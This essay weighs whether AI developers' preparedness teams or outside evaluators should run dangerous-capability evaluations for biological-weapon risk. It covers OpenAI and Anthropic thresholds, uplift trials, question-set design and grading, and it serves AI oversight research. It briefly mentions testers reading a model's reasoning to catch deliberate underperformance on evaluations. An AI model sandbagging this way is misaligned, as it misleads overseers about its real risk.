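# Who should run dangerous-capability evaluations: developers' preparedness teams or outside evaluators

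## What dangerous-capability evaluations are and who runs them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could substantially help someone cause severe harm, for example by making a biological weapon. Developers, the companies that train and release AI models, run these tests during training and again before a release. They hand part of the work to outside evaluators, which are separate organisations that write tests, run them or review the results. Developers usually report the results in a system card, a published document on a model's tests and safeguards.

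A developer has to choose its safeguards before anyone has misused the model, so it has no record of actual harm to go by. It uses the evaluation as a substitute. The quality of that substitute depends on the steps that connect the feared event to the number in the system card.

### From a feared harm to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rules for handling catastrophic risks, defines "severe harm" as an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For each area it tracks, OpenAI writes a threat model, an account of how a model could contribute to such an event. An area qualifies only if the causal route is plausible, tests can measure the relevant ability, and the harm is severe. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and it must have been out of reach with the tools of 2021,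 at least at that scale, at that cost, or for that kind of attacker. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research all qualify. Nuclear and radiological weapons are on a separate list for further study.

OpenAI derives a capability threshold from the threat model. The threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, that triggers stronger safeguards when a model reaches it. For weapons, the underlying quantity is uplift, which is how much better a person does a task with the model than without it. The direct way to measure uplift is an experiment on people, and OpenAI ran one with its model GPT-4. According to the website of AI CERTs, a training company, researchers randomly assigned 100 participants, half of them with doctoral-level laboratory expertise, to work with or without the model. The study covered five stages of creating a biological threat, with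 blinded scoring against rubrics that OpenAI had made with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy.

An experiment of that size is hard to repeat for every new model. OpenAI wrote in its framework that more frequent releases call for tests that scale, with periodic deeper studies to validate them. A scalable test is usually a set of questions or tasks that the model works through alone, and evaluators use the score as a proxy for uplift that nobody has measured.

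OpenAI's release of GPT-Rosalind-6 on 30 October 2026 shows how a developer uses test scores to rate a model's risk. The model is a version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model, for biology and drug development, and only organisations that OpenAI approves can use it. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that it answered 78.3 per cent of the questions correctly on a test of biological-risk knowledge that OpenAI developed with Gryphon Scientific. OpenAI treats 80 per cent on that test as an indicative threshold for its "High" rating. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 85.0 per cent. After this adjustment, the model passed the High threshold on three of four evaluations, and OpenAI kept the rating at High. The company added that the tests measure specific abilities and do not fully assess a model's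 capacity to cause biological harm.

On this test, then, the way refusals were counted determined which side of the line the model fell on. The method used is defensible, because treating refusals as plain errors would understate what someone could obtain if the refusals failed. GPT-6 Astra has the same weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) as GPT-Rosalind-6, the biology version, which OpenAI gave no extra training. Yet Astra scored 63.3 per cent on the same questions, 15 points lower, and refused 29.2 per cent of them, against 9.4 per cent for GPT-Rosalind-6. The two versions presumably have the same knowledge, and the gap comes from what each will answer.

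A cleaner remedy is to test a helpful-only model, a version that the developer trains to answer any request, including harmful ones. Even then, the score depends on elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance. Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. One elicitation technique is to ask the model each question 32 times and take the most frequent answer, as OpenAI did with GPT-Rosalind-6. In an October 2024 entry in the public history of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, conceded that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques. It judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low.

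Evaluation scores alone do not determine the rating. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends the level and type of safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. These judgements can go further than the evidence, sometimes deliberately. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied the High safeguards anyway as a precaution. OpenAI also makes decisions at more than one stage. Its November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), describes a safety review before a model may move from research to use by employees, and another before public release.

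### Thresholds for known and for novel weapons

High is one of OpenAI's two thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model reaches it if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and it counts only help beyond what unlimited access to the tools of 2021 would have given. For a High model, OpenAI requires security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before it releases the model outside the company.

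OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", comparable to a new biological agent in the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's most serious class, with high mortality and easy transmission. A model also counts as Critical if, when connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human involvement. OpenAI's rule is to halt further development of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

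This wording dates from April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in August that a new version was coming, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In late October, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still gave the April 2025 text as the one OpenAI applied.

Anthropic labels its two thresholds CB-1 and CB-2, for "chemical and biological". *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the system card for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, defines CB-1. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain, and to deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-1 concerns weapons that someone has already developed.

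CB-2 concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic changed the definition of this threshold on 26 May 2026, in version 3.3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms and policies, paraphrases both versions. Previously, a model met the threshold if it could assist moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Now it must be able to functionally substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. ConductAtlas notes that Anthropic describes the change as a clarification. But replacing a world-leading specialist seems harder than assisting a competent team, so comparisons of CB-2 findings from before and after May 2026 should allow for the difference.

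Both companies distinguish mainly between weapons that already exist and weapons that do not. For existing weapons, they worry about a model giving a novice skills that many trained biologists already have, while for new ones the model would have to give someone with expertise help that very few experts could provide. OpenAI's distinction is slightly less clear than Anthropic's, because the fully automated route to its Critical threshold also covers regulated agents, which are already known.

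Recent ratings fall between the two levels. OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biology and chemistry, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). It also treats GPT-Rosalind-6 as High in biology, but as Critical in cybersecurity. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, as reported by the news site gentic.news, concluded that the model met CB-1 but not CB-2, though Anthropic introduced protective measures for both levels. The novel-weapons threshold is therefore the one still in question for the strongest models, and a wrong answer about it would do the most harm.

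### The parties

A developer's preparedness team runs its dangerous-capability evaluations and reports on them. The name is OpenAI's, but it suits the equivalent staff at any developer. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Preparedness Team introduced the company's framework in late 2023. The *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, but an OpenAI spokesperson denied this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for biology and for cybersecurity. OpenAI says they all report to one head of safety. Constantin objects that no single team has an overview any longer.

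Two outside evaluators appear repeatedly in the biology sections of system cards. One, the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, has mainly helped design tests. It worked on the rubrics for the GPT-4 experiment and the knowledge test on which OpenAI scored GPT-Rosalind-6. Gryphon is now part of the professional services firm Deloitte, so some later system cards name Deloitte instead.

SecureBio, a nonprofit, writes question sets and agentic tasks, in which the model has to carry out several steps with software tools, and assesses models before their release. In *SecureBio AI*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026), the organisation's executive director and its director of AI, report that its AI team tripled its headcount in a year and that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited its evaluations in system cards or risk frameworks. SecureBio licenses its evaluations to several developers,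 recruits experts to provide human baselines (the scores of human specialists on the same questions), and has government contracts in the United States and the European Union. In 2025 it also helped developers build safeguards by supplying training datasets and lists of dangerous topics to filter out of models' training data. Mueller and Donoughe acknowledge that how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk "remains an open question".

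Government institutes also test models, chiefly the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute.

Outside evaluators' work varies considerably between arrangements. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes independent evaluations, where an outside team applies its own methods to the model, from methodology reviews, where outsiders examine tests that OpenAI ran itself. OpenAI also invites specialists to try the model on tasks from their own field. For GPT-5 and the earlier ChatGPT Agent, a panel of experts devised their own biological scenarios, put them to a helpful-only model, and scored how much the guidance would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. In a system card, "tested by external experts" can refer to any of these arrangements, which differ greatly in how much they can reveal.

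Outside testing of this kind is a few years old. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early model versions since it launched GPT-4 in 2023. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September of that year, and OpenAI followed with the Preparedness Framework in December. In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) released the system card for o3 and o4-mini, the first under the current version of the framework. The Safety Advisory Group found both models below High in every category, and the US and UK institutes had early access to test their biological capabilities. In July, Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) reported that OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5 in August. Outside evaluators also began to publish their own reports, in addition to having their results summarized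 by the developer. METR, a research nonprofit that measures how well models work autonomously, published one on GPT-5. In biology, SecureBio has issued several pre-release reports, including its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), which combines knowledge questions and agentic tasks with a manual assessment by its scientists.

### Five jobs in one evaluation

Deciding who should run an evaluation is easier when the work is divided into its five jobs. One party does not have to do all of them.

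1. Writing the questions. Someone has to turn the threat model into tasks with an answer key or a grading rubric. This calls for people who know the biology, and often for people who have done the laboratory work.
2. Running them. Whoever does this chooses the version of the model, the tools it may use and the number of attempts it gets. The figures for GPT-Rosalind-6 and Astra show how far the choice of version alone can move a score.
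3. Interpreting the scores. A percentage means little until someone compares it with what human experts achieve, decides how to count refusals, and states what the result implies about uplift.
4. Deciding. Someone rates the model against the capability threshold and determines which safeguards it needs and whether to release it. At OpenAI this job belongs to the company's leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group.
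5. Publishing. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for this job. They argue that the public needs to know what an evaluation tests, how the evaluators conducted it and how the results informed decisions.

The division of labour can differ even between models from the same developer. For the knowledge test in the GPT-Rosalind-6 card, Gryphon Scientific helped with the questions and OpenAI did the rest. For GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio tested the model before release with its own benchmarks, interpreted the scores and published a report under its own name, but OpenAI made the decision.

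## Which parts of an evaluation suit the developer and which suit outsiders

Developers largely decide how to divide these five jobs. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), developers' privileged information about their models lets them control what gets assessed, who conducts the tests, who pays and what the public learns. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more principled way to choose who does each job.

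### The Oxford memo

Their memo, which the Oxford Martin School published in January 2025, is about developing evaluations, which includes turning a threat model into questions, choosing an elicitation technique, building the software around the model and setting the grading criteria. The authors treat running the tests and interpreting the scores as separate activities, but concede that the boundary blurs. Someone who interprets a score may need to know in detail how the test was built. Designers who have to tune an elicitation technique to a particular model need about as much access to that model as the people who run the test.

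The paper distinguishes four arrangements for developing an evaluation. A government institute can do it alone, which keeps the work independent and secure and allows the use of classified information, but costs a lot and does nothing to build up evaluators elsewhere. The institute can also hire specialists and develop the evaluation jointly with them. It gains their expertise and keeps oversight, but has to coordinate the work. A public body, a foundation or a developer can instead fund an outside organisation to work independently. This increases the supply of evaluators and leaves room for experiments, although the funder has less control over quality. Lastly, a developer can build the evaluation itself, which is cheap and draws on deep expertise but creates a conflict of interest.

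One weakness of this scheme is that it treats a government grant and a payment from a developer as the same arrangement. An evaluator that depends on the company it tests is in a different position from one that does not, as the memo says elsewhere.

To choose between the arrangements, the memo announces nine criteria. It lists eight. Four concern the risk:

- how rare the necessary expertise is;
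- whether the work needs classified information;
- how urgently anyone needs the evaluation;
- how important it is that the people building it have good incentives to prevent the harm.

The other four concern the method:

- how much access to the model the work takes;
- how much it costs;
- how much technical skill it takes, for example in prompting;
- how easily someone else could verify that the finished evaluation works.

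The ninth may be the uncertainty of the risk, which the appendix rates for each of its examples but the list leaves out.

Thurnherr and colleagues warn against overstating the need for security clearances in biology, since much of the work can target abilities that are not sensitive in themselves, such as troubleshooting a laboratory method. They are more demanding about model access. If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, a malicious user could train the model further, so test designers need to be able to do the same. They add that it may be wise to evaluate some closed models as if they were open, because weights can leak.

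The memo applies its criteria in two steps. The first excludes anyone without the expertise, clearance, model access or money that the work requires. The second determines who among the rest is suitable. The memo says this step has three questions but numbers only two. They are who could develop an effective evaluation fastest, and who is independent enough, given how much it matters to prevent this particular harm. Judging independence raises a further question. If a capable actor's interests differ from the public's, would a public body notice that the evaluation did not work, and how long would that take? This is probably the most useful idea in the memo, because it gives a condition under which a developer can reasonably build tests for its own models.

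### Three worked cases

The memo sorts three example evaluations. One tests whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, and its testers have deep access to the model's workings. The potential harm is very large, the evaluation's designers may need classified information, and government weapons experts can contribute without weakening security, so the memo concludes that government institutes should develop such evaluations in-house.

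Another example is an uplift study of whether a model gives people information that helps them towards biological weapons. The potential harm is just as large, but the information is unclassified and the study needs little special access. The harm could come about by many uncertain routes, and few people are good at building such evaluations. The paper recommends that public bodies fund several third parties, and possibly also require developers to produce some verifiable evaluations of their own.

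In the remaining example, which concerns cyberattacks, the testers use black-box methods, meaning they see the model's answers but not its internals. Expertise exists both inside and outside government, and most of the necessary information is unclassified. The verdict is nearly identical to the one for the uplift study.

The memo therefore divides evaluations mainly by secrecy and depth of access. It adapts the framework in *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which drew on nine evaluation regimes in other industries. According to the memo, publicly accountable bodies in those industries took a larger part where the risks were high and the information was sensitive, though too much public involvement could make a regime less efficient. The memo applies the same pattern to AI. For the large unclassified remainder, it recommends outside evaluators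 and developers together, but does not say how much each should do. The memo's authors had varied stakes in the answer. They include a researcher at the UK institute, an engineer who has worked on evaluations at OpenAI, and Seth Donoughe of SecureBio.

### Are uplift studies cheap?

Thurnherr and colleagues assume that an uplift study would be "relatively low-cost" to develop, since it involves no lengthy technical or iterative process. A large trial has since shown how many resources one can require. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models in an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Earlier hands-on laboratory studies had at most ten participants.

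The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR (2026), a post by one of the people who ran it. The post lists the costs of two well-known sets of biology questions as $2.9 million for LAB-Bench and an estimated $0.4 million for SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, so the trial cost about two-thirds as much as the first and nearly five times as much as the second. The writer considers this affordable and says the real obstacle is finding people who can organise such a trial, but also wants more trials and so may be inclined to see the price as reasonable.

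Before the eight weeks began, the team had to design and pilot the laboratory tasks, obtain ethical approval and recruit participants. Much of that work is development by the memo's definition. It is therefore a weak defence of the memo to say that it covers only developing a study, and that most of the expense lies in running it.

A question set also has the advantage that anyone who holds it can use it to test the next model. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people with experience of running uplift studies, one of whom pointed out that testing another model means recruiting a new group of participants. METR notes that adding a model is easy while the participants are still in place, and that question sets lose value too, because models outscore the experts on most of them within months. Both points are fair, but a developer that finishes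 a model shortly after a trial ends gets no direct result for that model from the trial.

Cheaper studies answer narrower questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked only at a computer, and access to AI models raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The laboratory trial, with models of roughly the same generation, found no significant effect on completing the core tasks, so results from computer tasks are a poor guide to performance in a laboratory. Small laboratory studies can have too few participants for a statistically significant result. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes one such study, but reports that it was still useful for observing how people work with the model. Developers have also run small studies. The comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework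 for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes an Anthropic trial with 30 experts in 2024 and an Anthropic laboratory study with eight people in 2025.

The memo's claim that an uplift study needs no extensive access to the model also needs a correction. Outsiders can do without the weights, but they need the developer to keep one version of the model fixed for them. Several of the practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed could not tell which version their participants were using, and one described a model that began to refuse more requests after an unannounced update. If the model changes halfway through a three-month study, the researchers no longer know what they have measured.

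Outsiders should still run uplift studies, but for a different reason and on a different timetable. METR reports that developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and its planned release, and that four new frontier models came out while the trial was under way. A preparedness team cannot fit such a trial into that gap. METR therefore proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, to check whether the quicker tests still track real uplift. These trials would test several models together and be funded jointly by developers or run by government institutes. This works only if a developer can still tighten its safeguards after release, which rules out models with published weights.

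### What developers want from outsiders

Thurnherr and colleagues ask who should build a given evaluation, whereas developers usually start from their own testing and ask what outsiders could add. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build frontier models, holds that outside assessments complement internal safety work but do not replace it. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists three purposes for these assessments: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

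Confirmation means checking the developer's tests. Outsiders can repeat a test, review whether its design measures what the developer claims, or follow the developer's reasoning from the results to its conclusion about safety. Repeating a test takes time and computing power, may require infrastructure that the company cannot share securely, and gives slightly different results each time because models' answers vary. A review of the design cannot catch a mistake made while running the test. A review of the reasoning relies on documents, which describe how the developer meant a system to work. The Frontier Model Forum suggests repeating tests whose results are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold. By that standard, GPT-Rosalind-6's result on the knowledge test, just below OpenAI's indicative threshold, would have been a good candidate for repetition.

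Outsiders test the robustness of a developer's safety claim by examining it with a method they choose themselves, or by attacking the safeguards as a malicious user would. A conclusion is stronger if two teams reach it by different methods. But outsiders' methods vary in quality, and few people are both skilled in elicitation and deeply knowledgeable about a field such as virology.

Supplementation means lending the developer expertise or staff it lacks. Gryphon Scientific's help with OpenAI's knowledge test seems to be an example. Such help can make the developer's test much better, but it does not give anyone outside the company a second opinion on the result.

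OpenAI sorts its outside work a little differently, into independent evaluation, methodology review and expert probing. Independent evaluation corresponds to robustness. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests in areas including long autonomous tasks, deception, planning laboratory work and offensive hacking. It gave the testers early versions of the model and a selection of its own results. Biology and cybersecurity testers could test the model with and without safeguards, and several organisations could read its written reasoning, which might reveal deliberate underperformance.

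Methodology review is one part of confirmation. OpenAI chose it for its open-weight model gpt-oss, saying that few organisations outside the major developers have the infrastructure to repeat the tests. Expert probing, in which invited specialists try out the model, is closest to supplementation because the specialists' survey answers feed into OpenAI's own assessment. OpenAI distinguishes expert probing from red teaming, in which testers try to break particular safeguards.

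OpenAI's list does not include repeating the developer's own tests. This is a gap, because repeating a test is the most direct way to find an error in how a preparedness team ran or scored it.

### The practical strengths of each side

The developer's main practical advantage is time. Its staff can test a model at any point during training, well before anyone outside has seen it. For outside evaluators, a light round of automated tests takes one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, according to *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the British government institute UK AISI wrote in its first year or so. The deepest round, with experts and possibly an uplift study, takes several weeks. The institute saves time by designing and reviewing its tests before it receives the model. It has also considered doing most of the work on an earlier, similar version,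 though it says nobody has settled how similar the two must be.

Developers also have the computing power to train a model further for a test, and staff who know its quirks. Security is another reason to test in-house. An unreleased model is valuable to competitors, and a helpful-only version could be dangerous if misused, so each additional organisation with access adds risk.

Some of these advantages are easier to share than others. Hardly any outside organisation could acquire a major developer's computing power, but the developer can grant early access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that black-box access is too little for many rigorous audits. UK AISI asks for a helpful-only version, the ability to switch safeguards off, a way to train the model further, and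 regular technical discussions with the company's own testers. Thurnherr and colleagues mention that developers could provide more access without handing over the model, through special research interfaces or work on the company's own servers. When a developer says that outsiders could not have done a test, the reason may be that the outsiders lacked access rather than skill.

One reason to use outside evaluators is their expertise. A biosecurity specialist may recognise a dangerous application that an AI researcher would overlook, and a developer cannot keep a large permanent team for every field in which its model might do harm. Outsiders also bring methods from other disciplines, such as safety engineering. These methods matter most when a preparedness team has used the same approach for several models and has stopped questioning it.

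Outsiders can also compare models from different companies. A preparedness team rarely sees a competitor's model before release, and afterwards it normally sees the model only with its safeguards in place. An organisation like SecureBio, which has several developers as clients, can put the same questions to all their models. The comparison is sound only if the models are tested under the same conditions. The Frontier Model Forum warns that these evaluations have no technical standards, and that assessors' designs and analyses differ so much that their results are hard to compare. It is therefore more informative for one outsider to test several models in the same way than for a different outsider to test each model.

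The biggest practical weakness of outside evaluation is the shortage of outside evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the specialised organisations as a very young field, based entirely in the United States and the United Kingdom, and smaller than the government institutes. Researchers who probe a model without an agreement also risk losing access to it or receiving legal threats, according to the research that *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* reviews.

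### Applying the sort to question writing and novelty probing

Question writing and novelty probing both depend on expert biologists, but the memo's criteria give different results for them. Novelty probing tests whether a model can produce an answer or design that is not in the published record, which bears on the thresholds for novel weapons. The table applies the memo's criteria to both tasks, though the memo does not discuss novelty probing.

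| | Question writing | Novelty probing |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Biologists with laboratory experience | Leading researchers in the particular field |
| Sensitive information | Usually little | Possibly a lot, including the model's own answers |
| Access to the model | Little, since the questions suit any model | Extensive, with safeguards off and repeated attempts |
| Verification by others | Fairly easy: other experts can check questions and answers | Hard: no published answer exists |
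| Who is capable | Specialist organisations, government institutes, developers that hire biologists | Developers and outside experts working together, with government where the work needs classified information |
| Who is suitable | Outsiders, plus developers' own tests if others can verify them | Outside experts to set and judge the tasks, developers to provide the model and computing power |

The memo's condition of verifiability matters most in deciding who should write the questions. A developer has an interest in questions that make its model look safe, but a second group of biologists can read the questions, answer them and object to a bad one. A preparedness team can therefore write some of the questions, provided that it lets qualified outsiders see them. Outsiders remain the better first choice because they have the scarce expertise and can use the same questions for several companies.

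Novelty probing is harder to assign. The developer has the model, its tools and the computing power, but the people who know the field best mostly work elsewhere. METR expects studies of whether AI helps expert teams with novel weapon designs to be substantially harder than the trial with novices. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, success in new research is difficult to define, and the work needs stricter oversight. Novel designs also lack the answer key that makes a developer's own questions acceptable. If a preparedness team reports that its model's new design would not work, somebody with comparable expertise has to judge the design, and the developer should not be the only one to choose that person.

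## Writing the question set

A developer that wants to test a model's knowledge of dangerous biology can commission a question set, license one or write its own. OpenAI commissioned several sets from Gryphon Scientific and has also used questions from SecureBio, whose main set is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). The companies Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group used a quite different method to build the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark.

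Developers' preparedness teams and outside evaluators write question sets in roughly the same order. The organisers choose a step on the path to harm and recruit experts to write and review the questions. They then decide how to mark the answers, discard questions that a web search would answer, and measure how well human experts do. Finally, they set aside a holdout set of questions, which they share with no one, so they can later check whether the other questions have leaked.

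### Choosing a step on the path to harm

No question set can cover a whole attack, so the organisers have to decide which part of it to test. The reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues includes sample wording for explaining this choice. The imagined attackers are a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, trying to make a tightly regulated biological agent. The developer in the sample assumes that specialised laboratory techniques are a major barrier for such people, so it would be worrying if a model gave them doctoral-level advice on those techniques that they could follow. The developer tests for this with questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. If the real barrier is instead obtaining materials or escaping notice, a high score is much weaker evidence of danger.

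OpenAI's work with Gryphon broadly covers the whole process of creating a biological threat, which it divides into five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release), with questions on each. SecureBio concentrated on one part, practical laboratory work with viruses. SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from spring 2026, describes VCT as 322 questions on methods with both peaceful and harmful uses. The questions exclude both general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material.

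SecureBio later built two text-only tests modelled on VCT. For the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, a panel of experts identified the methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs. For the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a panel picked the pathogens whose misuse worried it most, and the questions ask about practical work with them. The choice of topic also affects whether models answer. Anthropic's Opus 4 refused over half of the molecular biology questions and over 90 per cent of the pathogen questions.

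Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) object in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* that most question sets are long lists with little connection between the items. They give the example of a model that fails 75 per cent of a test, but whose correct answers to the other 25 per cent amount to fairly complete instructions for one task. The average score would make this model look safe. Ten or twenty questions may also depend on the same ability, so that a small improvement in the model looks like a large one.

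Their Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark therefore starts from a hierarchy, in which the researchers divide broad categories of activity into elements and then into specific tasks. For each task, they list the queries an attacker might have before wording the prompts for the model. The hierarchy includes non-biological matters, such as keeping an operation secret. It also allows for attackers of different skill levels, because unskilled attackers are more likely to attempt an attack and have more to gain from a model's help. SecureBio has moved some way in this direction with its tests of AI agents. *ABC-Bench* (2026) recommends tasks that match the steps of a path to harm, so that evaluators can estimate whether a model could complete the whole path.

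A hierarchy is limited by what its developers know. Ackerman and colleagues concede that, as far as they know, nobody who has developed such a benchmark has planned or carried out a biological attack. Question writers therefore have to work from past cases and deduction, and may miss a route that a determined attacker would find. Gryphon and SecureBio face the same limit.

Question writers also disagree about whether to name real weapons agents. Many ask about safer organisms instead, so that the test itself does not become dangerous. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (2025), Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues argue that these substitutes can mislead. Public sources contain less about laboratory work with a controlled pathogen but more about its history as a weapon, so a model's ability with the real agent could be lower or higher than with the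 substitute. Their benchmark names real agents but has no answer key, which reduces the risk. The sample wording from McCaslin and colleagues reflects the opposite view, that a test without known weapons agents is still informative. This seems right for general bench skills, since the techniques carry over from one virus to another. It is less convincing for knowledge about a particular pathogen, which is presumably why SecureBio added the pathogen test.

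### Writing and reviewing the questions

OpenAI chose Gryphon for its experience with dangerous biological agents in a national security setting. Together they produced a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that experts learn in the lab and seldom write down. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), on an early AI agent for searching the web, the tacit-knowledge questions should require an outsider to track down the people who wrote the relevant papers or to know people in the field. The test also includes troubleshooting questions, which only someone who has tried the procedure should be able to answer.

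OpenAI has another tacit-knowledge test, which is easy to confuse with this one. OpenAI's *o3 mini system card*, from January 2025, lists it separately. Its questions are open-ended and come from the laboratory careers of expert virologists and molecular biologists. The 80 per cent expert baseline that OpenAI often cites is for the multiple-choice test.

Virology experts developed and reviewed the questions in VCT, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses the test on a new model, Beam. SecureBio also does quality control on evaluations for developers, as Mueller and Donoughe mention in their account of its work in 2025. By contrast, one nuclear security specialist at MIT, Jake Hecla, wrote all 309 questions in the two nuclear and radiological sets in the *Deep Research System Card*.

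Reviewers look for wrong answers and for questions that a competent person could read in two ways. But the more obscure a question is, the fewer people can review it. If only those who have tried a procedure know the answer, a virologist from a neighbouring specialty cannot tell a mistake in the answer key from a surprising fact. So the organisers need at least two people with the same narrow experience, and some specialties may not have many more than that.

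*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (2025), by Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, describes how the team built the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark. They collected over 7,000 candidate prompts through web-based generation, red teaming and searches of existing benchmarks. They then removed duplicates, assessed whether each remaining prompt could reveal uplift, and checked general quality, which left 1,010 prompts. Reusing existing benchmarks saves effort, but some of the resulting prompts may resemble material that models have already seen.

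### Deciding how to mark the answers

The format of a question can change its difficulty considerably. In early 2025, OpenAI gave its models 350 virology questions from SecureBio in single-choice form, where o3-mini scored 53 per cent and o1 scored 59 per cent, 18 points more than the older GPT-4o. The best version of the deep research agent reached 62 per cent, and every model beat the average human expert. SecureBio's own choice questions are multiple-response, so a model has to select all the correct statements and no others. In this format GPT-5.5, which is more than a year newer than those models, scored 52 per cent on VCT. The two question sets were not identical, so the format may not account for the whole difference. But it must matter, because a random guess among five options is right one time in five if exactly one is correct, and about one time in thirty if any combination could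 be.

Open-ended questions are more realistic and their answers are harder to guess, but they need a rubric. The most elaborate biology rubrics OpenAI has described come from its GPT-4 experiment, published as *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). Gryphon's specialists wrote five research tasks, one for each stage. Each task covered a different process and agent so that no participant would come away with a complete plan.

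Gryphon's rubrics gave up to ten points each for accuracy, completeness and innovation. A participant who missed an early step got no accuracy points for more advanced ones, because a real attempt would have failed at that point. Completeness covered the tacit details needed to carry out the steps. A Gryphon specialist with a doctorate in virology marked the answers blind. A second outside expert confirmed the marks, and OpenAI checked them again with an automated grader.

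In this experiment, Gryphon wrote the questions and did much of the marking, while OpenAI designed the study and interpreted the results. This division is sensible, although a firm that marks answers to its own questions may carry a mistake in the rubric through to the scores. The second marker was the main protection against this.

OpenAI reused Gryphon's long-form questions and rubrics for later models but had an AI model, a version of o1-preview without safety training, mark the answers. OpenAI compared this grader's marks with a biosecurity expert's and adjusted both the rubric and the grader in response. An automated grader makes it possible to test every new model quickly, but it may have the same gaps in knowledge as the models it marks, especially if the same company made both. The comparison with a human expert therefore needs repeating when the grader or the tested model changes.

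The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark has no answer key and relies entirely on human raters. In a pilot with one open-source model, 15 experts in microbiology, biosecurity and covert operations rated 942 answers. They scored each answer for accuracy, completeness, novelty and safety, and estimated how likely a user was to accept it. Each expert rated roughly 200 to 400 answers, for a total of 3,000 to 6,000 ratings. Unlike an answer key, human raters can detect a dangerous answer that no one anticipated. But they have to repeat the work for each new model, which is why *ABC-Bench* recommends designs that evaluators can mark quickly.

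### Removing what a web search answers

A model that repeats what anyone can find online adds little to an attacker's abilities. In an experiment with GPT-4, OpenAI directly measured what the model adds beyond the internet by giving every participant internet access and half of them the model as well. The participants were 50 experts and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology.

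On the ten-point accuracy scale, the experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on average than those without it, and the students 0.25 points higher. For completeness, the differences were 0.82 and 0.41 points. None of these differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". Participants with the model were no faster, and hardly anyone in either group proposed anything innovative.

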